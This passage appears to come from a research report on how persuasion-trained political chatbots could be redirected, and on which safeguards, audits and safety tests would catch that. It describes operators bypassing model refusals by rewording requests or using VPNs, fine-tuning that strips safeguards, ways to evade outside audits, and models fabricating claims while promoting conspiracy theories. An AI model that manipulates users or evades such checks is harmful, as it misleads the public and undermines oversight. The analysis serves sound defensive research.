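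Such data also show which opinions move most easily. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a disclosure experiment that used 60 policy positions, chosen from 688 in the British experiments because AI had been especially persuasive on them, with effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points. The choice was reasonable, since the experiment was meant to study how to weaken persuasion and so needed positions on which AI was persuasive. A campaign could use the same ranking to decide where to spend its money.

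A government might want the conversations in order to identify its opponents. The British researchers collected participants' party, ideology and confidence in their opinions, among other details. This information was almost no use for persuasion, but a record of who thinks what could be dangerous to the people in it. Anthropic describes an Iranian unit that had Claude go through hundreds of thousands of social media posts to choose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. The logs of a political chatbot with named users would let such a unit find opponents without that search.

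The channel is probably the most valuable of the four to a developer or a government, and outsiders can't copy it. In the Rybar case, a user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827. Anthropic likewise found that most of the material from its nine cases drew little or no real engagement, and that the widest genuine reach came through state radio and television.

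Trust matters as well as size. In the disclosure experiment, telling people that the chatbot meant to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. That is about as much as the reward model added to the Llama models' persuasive effect. If someone secretly changed the goal of a chatbot that people believed to be neutral, perhaps because their city or school recommended it, the chatbot would avoid that loss.

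### What training adds to a prompt

The documented cases support the objection that a bad actor could simply prompt an ordinary model. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to OpenAI, the wider effort had at least hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines.

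Much of what these operators wanted from a model was labour. The operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for code to automate logins to social media accounts, and a Kenyan operator had Claude turn finished talking points into batches of exactly 50 tweets. A more persuasive model would not have helped much with either task.

The British experiments allow a rough comparison between persuasion training and the alternatives. All the figures below come from Hackenburg and colleagues.

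| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Asking for facts and evidence, not just persuasiveness | 2.3 |
| Adding the reward model to two Llama models | 2.3 |
| Adding the reward model to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |

One well-chosen instruction increased persuasiveness as much as the reward model did, and OpenAI's next version, released seven months later, increased it more. These gains can be combined, so someone who already had the best instructions might still want the reward model, but it would make sense to try the cheaper improvements first.

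Lead author Kobi Hackenburg concluded in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* that "very small, widely-available models" can become as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. This holds for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 points and which the small Llama model matched after gaining about 3. But the March 2025 version reached 11.8 without any help.

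Still, a gain of 2 or 3 points is large for a small model. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion. By that estimate, the average gain of 2.32 points for the two Llama models matches the effect of about 18 times the computing power (10 to the power of 2.32/1.83). The researchers warn that such gains could help people with few resources get around the safeguards on the largest proprietary models.

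The gain may be smaller in practice, however. The researchers had given the Llama models in the experiment only generic conversation training. Someone downloading a model for real use would normally choose the version its developer had already post-trained, and models with that kind of post-training gained the least from the reward model. The gain may therefore depend more on how thoroughly a model has been post-trained than on whether it is open or closed.

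The open-weight models available in late 2026 are much stronger than those Llamas, and their developers have already given them extensive post-training. If they respond as the commercial models did, the same reward model would add less than a point. This is an extrapolation, since no published experiment has tried it.

It is not an upper limit either, since the larger gap between the two versions of GPT-4o came from post-training by OpenAI, a well-equipped company. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that powerful actors with private access to such methods could gain an advantage. Releasing a small depolarizing model trained by a university group would add little to what a propagandist can already download. Releasing a frontier model that a company had spent heavily on making persuasive could add much more. Publishing the reward model or the conversations would let other people repeat some of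 the work on later models.

Actors barred from commercial models often get access anyway, so they may gain less from an open release than one might expect. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but three Iranian state-aligned operations reached Claude using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Russian operators also reached ChatGPT by VPN, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). But using these models exposed them. The Iranian users kept mentioning their institutions and roles in conversation, and OpenAI uncovered a fake research institute after it began investigating some AI-generated posts.

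Such groups can already work unobserved with an ordinary open-weight model, so one trained to persuade would give them only extra persuasiveness.

### Who would listen

These gains are all per conversation, so they depend on people being willing to talk to the chatbot. Participants in the British experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to have such conversations outside a study a critical bottleneck.

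Suppose a million people have access to a political chatbot and 2% of them have a long political conversation with it. If each conversation moves the user by 7.3 points, which is the average for the Llama models without the reward model, the million people move by about 0.15 points on average. Adding the reward model raises this to 0.19. The operator could get the same improvement by raising the share of people who talk to the chatbot from 2% to a little over 2.6%, so a propagandist might reasonably prefer to spend the money on advertising.

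Conversation may not be the best use of people's limited attention. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message from it, but the conversation took about nine minutes and the message takes about one to read. This may partly explain why most known operations produce posts and articles. The effect of talking to GPT-4o also fades. Between 36% and 42% of it remained a month later, so a campaign would need to talk to people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them.

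When the British experiments appeared in December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. The most popular video that OpenAI found in the campaign against Takaichi had four views. But investigators can count only the operations they find, and the most successful ones may have gone unnoticed.

Political campaigns already have an audience for a trained persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that volunteers use texting platforms for two-way conversations with voters, with measurable effects on how people behave. A campaign could replace these volunteers with a chatbot. Because it already has the conversations, an extra 2 points in each would be worth having.

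Rival campaigns would probably do the same, and their effects might partly cancel out. The conspiracy experiments offer some support for this, since a second chatbot more than reversed the first one's effect. If two campaigns reached the same voters with equally good chatbots, most of the 7 points might disappear, but a side with a better-trained model could keep its 2-point advantage. Persuasion training would then matter more than its modest share of the total effect suggests.

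Opposing messages also cancel out only if people hear both, and campaigns choose whom to contact. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. If conservatives talked only to a conservative chatbot and liberals only to a liberal one, the country's average opinion might stay the same while the two groups moved further apart.

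## What can keep a persuasive model to its approved purpose

The simplest safeguard researchers have tested is an instruction to tell the truth. In Study 3 of the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues had 818 people talk to standard GPT-4o about a theory they were unsure of. The system prompt no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and included the rule that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". When GPT-4o argued for a theory under this rule, belief rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the earlier study without it. When it argued against one, belief fell by 11.0 points, about as much as in the earlier study.

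The rule therefore made the chatbot almost no less effective at its approved use. But the conspiracy theories were nearly all false, and the researchers who wrote the prompt wanted the rule to work. Someone redirecting a depolarizing chatbot might have a goal that true facts can support, or might delete the rule.

### How the truth rule worked

When GPT-4o argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% without the rule to 5.9% with it. The model could evidently distinguish many of its false claims from its true ones.

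Persuasion dropped partly because the model complied less often with instructions to promote a theory. Its compliance rate on those prompts fell from 97% to 85%. The model often started with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the conversations where it failed to comply, belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points.

The model's arguments were also weaker when it did comply. In those conversations, its effect was roughly 8 points, or 64% of its effect without the rule. If it had complied every time, the overall effect would have been about 8 points instead of 4.6. By this rough arithmetic, weaker arguments account for about 4 of the 7 points lost and noncompliance for the other 3, though Costello and colleagues put more weight on noncompliance. The split matters because a determined user can reword a request until the model complies, but the arguments stay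 weaker for as long as the rule is in force.

Costello and colleagues did not preregister Study 3 separately, and they label its results exploratory. The comparison with the earlier study also uses separately recruited groups, with average ages of 48 and 59. A difference between the groups probably doesn't explain the result, though, because arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both.

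Some of the effect survived because a model can mislead people without saying anything false, which is called paltering. A chatbot promoting the theory that the Moon landing was staged could truthfully say that NASA lost its original recordings of the first moonwalk, without mentioning that broadcast copies survive. In the most accurate quarter of the Study 3 conversations, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 5.1 points. An operator who checked each claim separately would find little wrong with such a conversation.

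### Rules trained into the model

Whoever writes a system prompt can remove any rule in it. Study 4 tested models whose prompts permitted lying, which left only the safeguards built in by the developer. It randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models with default safety settings. The table shows the results for each model when it was prompted to promote a theory.

| Model | Compliance rate | Plainly false claims | Change in belief (points) |
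|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Anyone using it to spread conspiracy theories would have reduced belief in them. Costello and colleagues conclude that a capable model can have such a safeguard, but that developers have to design it deliberately, since the other three models didn't have it.

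Of the three compliant models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that telling a model to fabricate evidence didn't make it more persuasive. A low rate of false claims therefore doesn't show that a model would be harmless if misused.

In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the chatbot argued against a theory, the share of people who would publicly post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for a theory had much smaller effects. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases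 was statistically significant.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, partly because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This caution would slow the spread of a conspiracy theory, but it would do less to slow a campaign about tax or immigration, where people can state either view without looking foolish. It does not restrain how people vote, because they vote in private.

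Other tests suggest that trained-in safeguards work better on some topics than others and can weaken between releases. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic how readily their models tried to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalization. Newer versions of all three companies' models then did so far less often. But Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, complied with almost any such request, while GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Claude's 97% compliance rate in Study 4 shows that a developer can largely stop a model from attempting persuasion on radicalization without stopping it on conspiracy theories.

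It is unclear whether GPT-5.2's successors resist as it did. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which ten models had to write a post backing each of 540 false claims. GPT-5.5 never refused, Claude Opus 5 refused three times and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times. But the test counted only explicit refusals, and GPT-5.2 had mostly resisted by arguing the other side. Models may also treat writing a post for simulated readers as less harmful than misleading a person in conversation.

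*DeflectBench* (2026) tested whether four models would write deliberately fallacious arguments. Two of them almost never refused. Claude and GPT-5.5 often did, but their refusals depended more on how the request was worded than on the claim. A customer who keeps rewording a request may therefore get past this kind of safeguard, like the Russian operator who overcame Claude's objection by giving his political criteria neutral labels.

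### Goals with no false claim at their centre

Political polarization is mostly about questions such as how many immigrants to admit or how high the minimum wage should be. Existing refusals offer almost no protection on such questions. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, which covered in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants and the minimum wage, the models complied in every conversation. In the second, which used newer models including GPT-5, the one exception was that Claude discussed both sides of the argument instead of persuading the participant.

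Arguing for a lower minimum wage is legitimate, and a model that refused to do it would be useless to a debating society or an honest campaign, so this compliance isn't obviously a failure. But it also means the model probably wouldn't refuse if a customer tried to turn a depolarizing chatbot into a partisan one.

Requiring the model to say only true things wouldn't help much either. Ordinary policy questions usually offer true material for both sides, unlike the conspiracy theories that participants named, of which an automated fact-check rated 91% false and only 2% true. Walter's prompt for the Ukraine chatbot contained accurate arguments for more aid and accurate arguments for less, so someone could redirect the chatbot by deleting one list, and every remaining statement would pass a fact-check.

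A truth rule would still be worth having, because persuasion training tends to make models less accurate and the rule would limit that harm whatever the goal. But on policy questions, it would do little to control which way the chatbot moves people's views.

A stricter rule would let the model inform people but forbid it to persuade them. The evidence suggests that such a model could still change beliefs, which is both a benefit and a risk. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied the original experiments on people who already believed a conspiracy theory. In one condition, they told the model to inform rather than persuade, while still giving relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell about as much as under the usual instruction. Only a ban on using facts and reasoning substantially weakened the effect.

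An honest developer could therefore adopt the stricter rule without losing much of the effect. However, the group that received it had only 127 people, and the researchers had planned the sample size to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss. The result also means that a model can change minds while it is "only informing", so a propagandist who chose which facts were relevant might lose little influence by obeying the rule.

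A rule of balance would constrain the direction of persuasion by requiring the model to give each user the best facts on both sides. This would make one-sided advocacy difficult, but it would also rule out Walter's method, which works by telling people at opposite ends of the scale different things. A developer who accepted the rule would end up with something closer to the Socratic chatbot in *Beyond argumentation*, which has no target position that someone could replace and still made people with extreme positions more moderate, at least at first.

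Choosing between these designs partly means deciding how much effect to give up. A city that wants calmer public meetings may be better off buying a weaker chatbot that has no target to redirect. A developer who insists on a target has to rely more on safeguards outside the model.

### Warning users

Merely telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't protect them from being persuaded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes how 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot under different notices. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label gave people little new information because nearly everyone already knew that the chatbot was an AI.

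A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade. This group's attitudes moved by 6.3 points, about half as much. People also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly.

Such a notice depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. A developer could secretly change a chatbot's goal and keep displaying the old one, which might make people less suspicious than if there were no notice.

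A general warning avoids this problem because whoever writes it doesn't need to know the chatbot's goal. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 American participants. Some were told that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may emphasize one side of an issue. Across the two experiments, warnings cut attitude change by about 48%. Also telling participants which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

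A school, a newspaper or an election authority could give this warning without the developer's cooperation. It is less certain how long the warning would work, because participants read it just before the conversation, and people soon stop noticing warnings they see every day.

Warnings may also weaken the approved use. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably reduce its effect on conspiracy beliefs. In the political experiments, warnings reduced the effect by about half. A depolarizing chatbot usually argues about policy, so the loss would probably be closer to that in the political experiments. Walter's chatbot told people that it favoured the moderate position and still moved them, but nobody has measured how much further it would have moved them without saying so.

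### Checking the chatbot from outside

Users can't be relied on to notice that a chatbot is covertly persuading them. In the universal basic income experiment from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, people whose chatbot secretly argued against their position rated it about 0.12 standard deviations more biased and 0.13 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These small average differences might eventually drive away some of a company's customers, but they wouldn't be enough for any particular user to detect the persuasion. People who use a depolarizing chatbot also expect it to disagree with them, so they have less reason to find an argument suspicious.

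The same researchers point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by regularly sending the same prompts and comparing the replies. A depolarizing chatbot with a published target would be fairly easy to audit this way. Suppose the target is point 4 on a seven-point scale. An auditor could pose as a person at point 2 in many conversations and as a person at point 6 in many others, and record which way the chatbot argues. A chatbot still aimed at 4 would argue upward with the first person and downward with the second, while one that someone had redirected toward 7 would argue upward with both.

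This test would detect even a bias trained into the model. Publishing the system prompt also helps, because the auditor can then compare the chatbot's replies with its stated aim. An operator could try to evade the test by recognizing auditors, or by redirecting the chatbot only for users in one region, so the auditor's accounts must look like those of real users.

Neither measure shows whether the approved target was reasonable. If an operator rewrites the survey question so that its midpoint favours one party, the chatbot will still pass the audit.

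If an audit comes too late, people who have already talked to the chatbot can still receive a correction. The earlier finding was that corrections reverse the effect of false arguments. In Study 4, participants who had heard arguments against a theory received the same kind of correction and kept their new, more accurate beliefs. A correction can thus undo misleading persuasion without undoing honest persuasion, while a warning is less selective.

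However, the conditions were very favourable to the correcting model, which received the full transcript and the persuader's system prompt and was asked to rebut false claims. If a redirected chatbot argued for a policy using true statements, there would be few false claims to rebut, and someone would instead have to explain what the chatbot had left out.

### Which safeguard stops whom

The measures differ most in who has to cooperate for them to work.

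| Safeguard | Whom it hinders most | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth rule in a prompt the provider controls | Customers promoting falsehoods | Choose a goal that true facts can support |
| Truth rule trained into the model | Customers promoting falsehoods | Reword the request or fine-tune the model |
| No target position | Anyone hoping to reuse a trained persuader | Ask leading questions or use another model |
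| Private reward model and conversations | Outsiders with little money | Collect new conversations |
| Hosted access instead of open weights | Outsiders and customers | Use another developer's open-weight model |
| Published prompts and outside audits | Developers and governments acting in secret | Publish a false prompt or evade the auditors |
| Warnings to users | Anyone, if a third party gives the warning | Reach people who haven't seen it |
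| Later correction | Anyone spreading false claims | Mislead with true statements |

Hosted access is the strongest safeguard against customers repurposing the model, because the provider can put its own rules above the customer's instructions, watch for misuse and close accounts. With open weights, a rule in the system prompt offers no protection, since whoever runs the model can delete the rule.

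A rule trained into the model is harder to remove, but fine-tuning can remove it. FAR.AI did this to the version of GPT-4o in Study 1, even though the public can't download GPT-4o's weights. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore has to check what customers do with it, or it gives up part of the advantage of hosting the model. Fine-tuning also raised the share of plainly false claims the model made when arguing against conspiracy theories, from 4.5% for the standard version to 11.8%.

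Removing the safeguards barely increased GPT-4o's compliance with requests to promote conspiracy theories, because the standard version already complied 97% of the time. So the experiment doesn't show how easily someone could undo GPT-5.2's much stronger resistance. *It's the Thought that Counts*, an earlier FAR.AI paper, found that bypassing safeguards can make models more likely to try to persuade people on harmful topics.

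Outsiders may not need to fine-tune a model. In a five-week course project that repeated part of that work, Begmuratov gave four open-weight models 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories. The models tried to persuade the user in 85% to 100% of cases. The project was small, but it suggests that keeping a depolarizing model off the internet denies outsiders its extra skill but still leaves them many other models that will attempt persuasion of this kind.

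Keeping the reward model and the conversations private conflicts with normal scientific practice. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, published their code and replication materials so that others could check the results. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the methods and summary results, and to share the reward model and individual conversations only with researchers who agree not to pass them on. Either restriction would delay a poor group more than a state, which could pay for its own conversations.

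A developer can undo any safeguard it controls. It can delete its truth rule, retrain its model or change the target. It can also weaken a safeguard by accident. When Wei and colleagues gave models clean examples before persuasion training, much of the benefit faded as the training continued. To make a credible promise, a developer has to give some control to others, for example by letting an independent body run the audits and publish the results without needing the developer's permission.

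A government with power over the developer is even harder to guard against, because it may be able to order the change and forbid the audit. Researchers abroad could test the chatbot if they had access, as they did with Chinese models, and users could still hear warnings from other sources. But if the government also controlled those sources, it would have been safer not to build a trusted political chatbot whose target officials could change.

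## How safety tests measure persuasion

A dangerous-capability test measures how well a model can do something harmful, usually before its developer decides whether to release it. Testers often instruct the model to be as harmful as it can, because they want to know what a determined user could make it do. They then compare the result with an older model's, with people's, or with a fixed threshold. Success at hacking is easy to check, since the model either breaks into the test machine or doesn't. Persuasion is harder to score because the result is a change in someone's mind, so testers need either real people or a substitute for them.

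### Before-and-after studies with people

The most direct test records people's opinions before and after they talk to a model that has been told which position to argue for on a given topic. The score is how much their opinions change compared with those of another group. A high score shows that the model can change the opinions of similar people, on similar topics, in a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, used this method for research in their British experiments.

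Google uses persuasion tests to check new models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the United Kingdom. In the chatbot groups, 421 people talked to a model instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments about the topic. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers recorded whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause. The score was an odds ratio comparing the chatbot with the flashcards, as in DeepMind's nine studies.

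The comparison model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models beat the cards on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The results did not come near the alert threshold, which Google sets below the critical capability level (CCL) as an early warning. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL for harmful manipulation.

The lack of a significant difference between the models is weak evidence that they were equally persuasive. If about half the participants change their minds, then even with 421 people per model, the study would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 10 percentage points or more. The reward model in the British experiments moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 0–100 scale. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, only about 5 more people in 100 would change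 their opinion by more than a given amount. Google's verdict depends on the threshold rather than on this comparison, but a study of this size could easily miss a gain from persuasion training.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. At that ratio, if the cards used for comparison changed the minds of 20 people in 100, the chatbot would change about 47.

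Neither document gives the odds ratio that would trigger an alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came. The maximum odds ratio also depends on what the researchers test. In DeepMind's nine studies, Gemini 3 Pro reached 4.76 on one measure in finance, where the cards were particularly weak.

By October 2026, Google DeepMind had expanded its coverage of harmful manipulation from about three pages in the Gemini 3 Pro report to about 15 in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The newer report includes a section on independent outside testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate sections for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, but none for manipulation.

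### Comparison with human-written arguments

OpenAI's ChangeMyView test compared the persuasiveness of models with that of ordinary internet users, using posts from Change My View, the Reddit forum that also supplied LlamaLo's early training material. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, describes the procedure. Models wrote replies meant to change the original poster's mind, and human raters scored the persuasiveness of these replies and of real ones from the forum. A model's score is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one, so a model as persuasive as the forum's users would score 50%.

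o3-mini scored 82%, according to AI News' *OpenAI’s AI Models Are Now More Persuasive Than Most Reddit Users*. This doesn't mean that it changed 82% of people's minds. The raters judged how persuasive a reply was, and the person who held the opinion never saw it. The typical reply on an internet forum is also a fairly low standard. OpenAI itself treated only scores above 95% as clearly superhuman.

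This test would be a poor measure of how training had changed a depolarizing chatbot's ability to persuade. It scores a single message, so it doesn't measure how well the chatbot answers objections in conversation. It also has little room to show improvement once a model wins most comparisons.

OpenAI used such tests to rate each model's persuasion risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) rated o1 medium in December 2024, and o3-mini received the same rating the following month. Under the rules OpenAI (2024) published with o1's scorecard, the company could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a high persuasion rating would have blocked release.

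That system ended when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini, published the same month, instead reports capability tests for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Outside researchers, including Costello and colleagues, have since tested some of OpenAI's newer models on people.

### Games between models

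A cheaper kind of test replaces the human with another model. In MakeMePay, which OpenAI used for o1, one model plays a con artist instructed to get a donation, and the other plays a potential victim with an imaginary $100 to spend. One score is the share of conversations in which the victim pays anything, and another is the share of the money the victim gives away. A con artist that always asks for $2 could do very well on the first score and badly on the second. High scores on both show that the model can persuade another model to give away imaginary money, though a person with real money may be more careful.

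MakeMeSay tests whether a model can steer a conversation without revealing why. The attacking model receives a secret codeword and must get the defending model to say it first. If the codeword were "harvest", for example, the attacker might start a conversation about what farmers do in autumn. The attacker loses if the defender guesses the codeword or doesn't say it within 15 turns. The score is the share of games the attacker wins, and a high score suggests skill at hidden influence.

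xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses this game as its only test of harmful manipulation. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini that doesn't reason before answering, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI calls the test "particularly simple" and concludes from the poor score that the model's persuasive abilities don't pose a significant risk.

Grok 4's record suggests that a model can be bad at this game and still be good at persuading people. It won only 13% of its games, but it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 20.9 points when Costello and colleagues tested it on people. The game rewards a model for getting another model to say a single word without revealing that goal. Persuading people about politics seems to depend more on supplying relevant facts, which the game hardly involves.

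Another result in xAI's card is more relevant to redirection. In an automated audit, testers gave the models system prompts that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of these scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4, and xAI describes the increase as a side effect of following system prompts more closely. The audit covered misuse in general rather than persuasion. But rewriting the system prompt is the simplest way to redirect a depolarizing chatbot, and this is easier when the model follows its prompt more closely.

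### Tests of willingness

A model that could persuade people may still refuse to try. *It's the Thought that Counts*, a paper from the research organization FAR.AI, introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures how often a model tries. The test instructs the model to persuade a user of a claim. A second model plays the user, and a third judges whether each reply is an attempt to persuade. The test doesn't measure whether the attempts would convince anyone.

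The claims range from harmless ones, such as that cake is better than pie, to clearly harmful ones. Kowal and colleagues report that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried to persuade almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, but less often on clearly harmful topics.

Results can depend heavily on what testers count as a failure. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in the February 2026 retest by Kowal and colleagues. Outside testers working with Google had sent an earlier version of the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalization and harm to democracy. Google DeepMind reports that few responses were "overtly harmful". The prompts differed, so both findings may be right. A civil, well-written argument for an extreme position could also count as an attempt to persuade without a classifier flagging it as overtly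 harmful.

Training a depolarizing chatbot can't raise its score on this test much, because ordinary models already try to persuade nearly every time on controversial political topics. The version that Chang and colleagues used is more informative. Nobody tells the model to persuade the user, so the score shows whether training has made it offer arguments unprompted. A developer could run both versions before and after tuning at little cost, because neither needs human participants. The UK AI Security Institute's public collection of tests includes a ready-made implementation, *APE*.

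### What a test of the released model can miss

Safety tests usually measure persuasion by prompting a finished model. If that model is later post-trained for persuasion, the version people use could be more persuasive than the published score indicates.

The timing of companies' tests adds to the problem. OpenAI ran its two human persuasion tests for o3-mini on a nearly final version, then made what it calls small incremental improvements in post-training. It ran its other new tests on the final version but decided that the earlier persuasion results still applied. This was probably reasonable because studies with people are slow and the changes were small, but it would not be reasonable for a change aimed at persuasion. In the British experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

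Google tests the first public version of a new frontier model and tests later versions if they have important new abilities or perform substantially better. Google DeepMind looks for such changes with automated tests in areas including coding, reasoning and languages. A version tuned to change minds might score the same as before on these tests and so not trigger a new persuasion study.

The alert threshold has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below it, models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the CCL. This is reasonable when abilities grow fairly steadily, but training aimed directly at persuasion could raise that ability much faster than the rest.

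The gap between the two GPT-4o versions was about six times the 0.6-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues got from adding a reward model to commercial models. A threshold with a reasonable margin would absorb the smaller gain, but it might not absorb the larger one.

Monitoring how people use a model after release only partly shows how persuasive it is. Investigators can often see how far a message spread, but a post with a million views may not have changed anyone's mind.

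### Testing a tuned depolarizing chatbot

Before releasing a depolarizing chatbot, a developer needs to know whether it would give someone a better persuader than they could already get. This question is narrower than the one the transfer experiment proposed earlier would address.

Measuring the risk of releasing a tuned chatbot requires testing at least three models: the tuned chatbot, the same model before tuning, and the most persuasive model that anyone can already download. Suppose they move people 9, 6 and 10 points toward a goal that the developer never approved. Tuning has added 3 points, which is a reason for concern about the training method. But a propagandist with good hardware would still do better with the public model, so the release would mainly help people who can only run a small model like the tuned chatbot.

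Testers should have the same access and tools as a misuser would. If the finished system uses a reward model to choose among candidate replies, the testers should keep it on and change what it rewards. If customers will be able to write the system prompt, the testers should rewrite it. If the developer plans to release the weights, the testers should spend a fixed amount of time and computing power fine-tuning the chatbot toward another goal, because someone else could do the same.

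The test should include at least two kinds of unapproved goal. One is to move undecided people toward one end of the scale on issues from the chatbot's training, with half the conversations aimed at each end. Another is to argue one side of issues that its training didn't cover. Testers should try several prompts on each model and use the one that works best for it, since Chen and colleagues found that an instruction that helps one model can hurt another. A single prompt written for the tuned chatbot would make the other two models look weaker than they are.

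The testers should report the compliance rate and the accuracy of the model's claims alongside the change in opinion. They should also measure people's warmth toward their political opponents, because a redirected chatbot that moved opinions no further than the untuned model could still do extra harm by making people angrier with the other side.

The developer has to decide in advance how large a gain in persuasiveness would be unacceptable. Suppose the limit is 2 points and, in the test, the tuned chatbot is 1 point more persuasive than the untuned one. The table shows what the developer can conclude from that result with groups of different sizes, if individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points.

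| People per model | 95% interval for the gain (points) | Rules out a gain of 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2.9 to 4.9 | No |
| 1,600 | −0.4 to 2.4 | No |
| 6,400 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes |

In the two smaller studies, the gain isn't statistically significant, and a careless developer could report that tuning made no difference. The gain is significant in the largest study, which is also the only one that shows it is below the limit. A safety test should therefore pass a chatbot only if the whole confidence interval for the gain is below the limit. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to run small studies.

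### Cost and consent

Testing three models with two kinds of goal, and 1,600 people in each group, would require 9,600 participants. Paying them £10 an hour for 15 minutes each would cost £24,000. Groups of 6,400 would raise this to £96,000. A large AI company could easily afford either, but the larger sum might exceed a university group's budget for the project. Even a company would struggle to repeat the study for every version it trains. It could run cheap tests on each version and save the human study for the one it intends to release.

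The test also tries to persuade participants in ways the developer hopes nobody will use on the public, so an ethics committee should review it first. Google DeepMind had its study approved by an in-house committee of outside academics. Participants consented, but fully warning people in advance would defeat much of the purpose, since warnings weaken political persuasion. Researchers can instead ask people to agree not to learn the chatbot's goal until the end of the study.

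At the end of a persuasion test, researchers should correct any false claims and present the strongest arguments the chatbot left out. Ideally, they should also avoid running tests in the weeks before an election, when participants could vote before any effect wears off.

Researchers cannot ethically test some kinds of persuasion on people, such as recruitment to a terrorist group. For these topics, they can do little more than test whether a model is willing to try to persuade a simulated user. Developers have to infer the model's ability to persuade real people from tests on safer topics.

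The study would also produce thousands of conversations labelled with changes in opinion. Many would show how to push people toward an unapproved goal, so the developer should protect the conversations as carefully as the original training data.

### What simulated listeners can add

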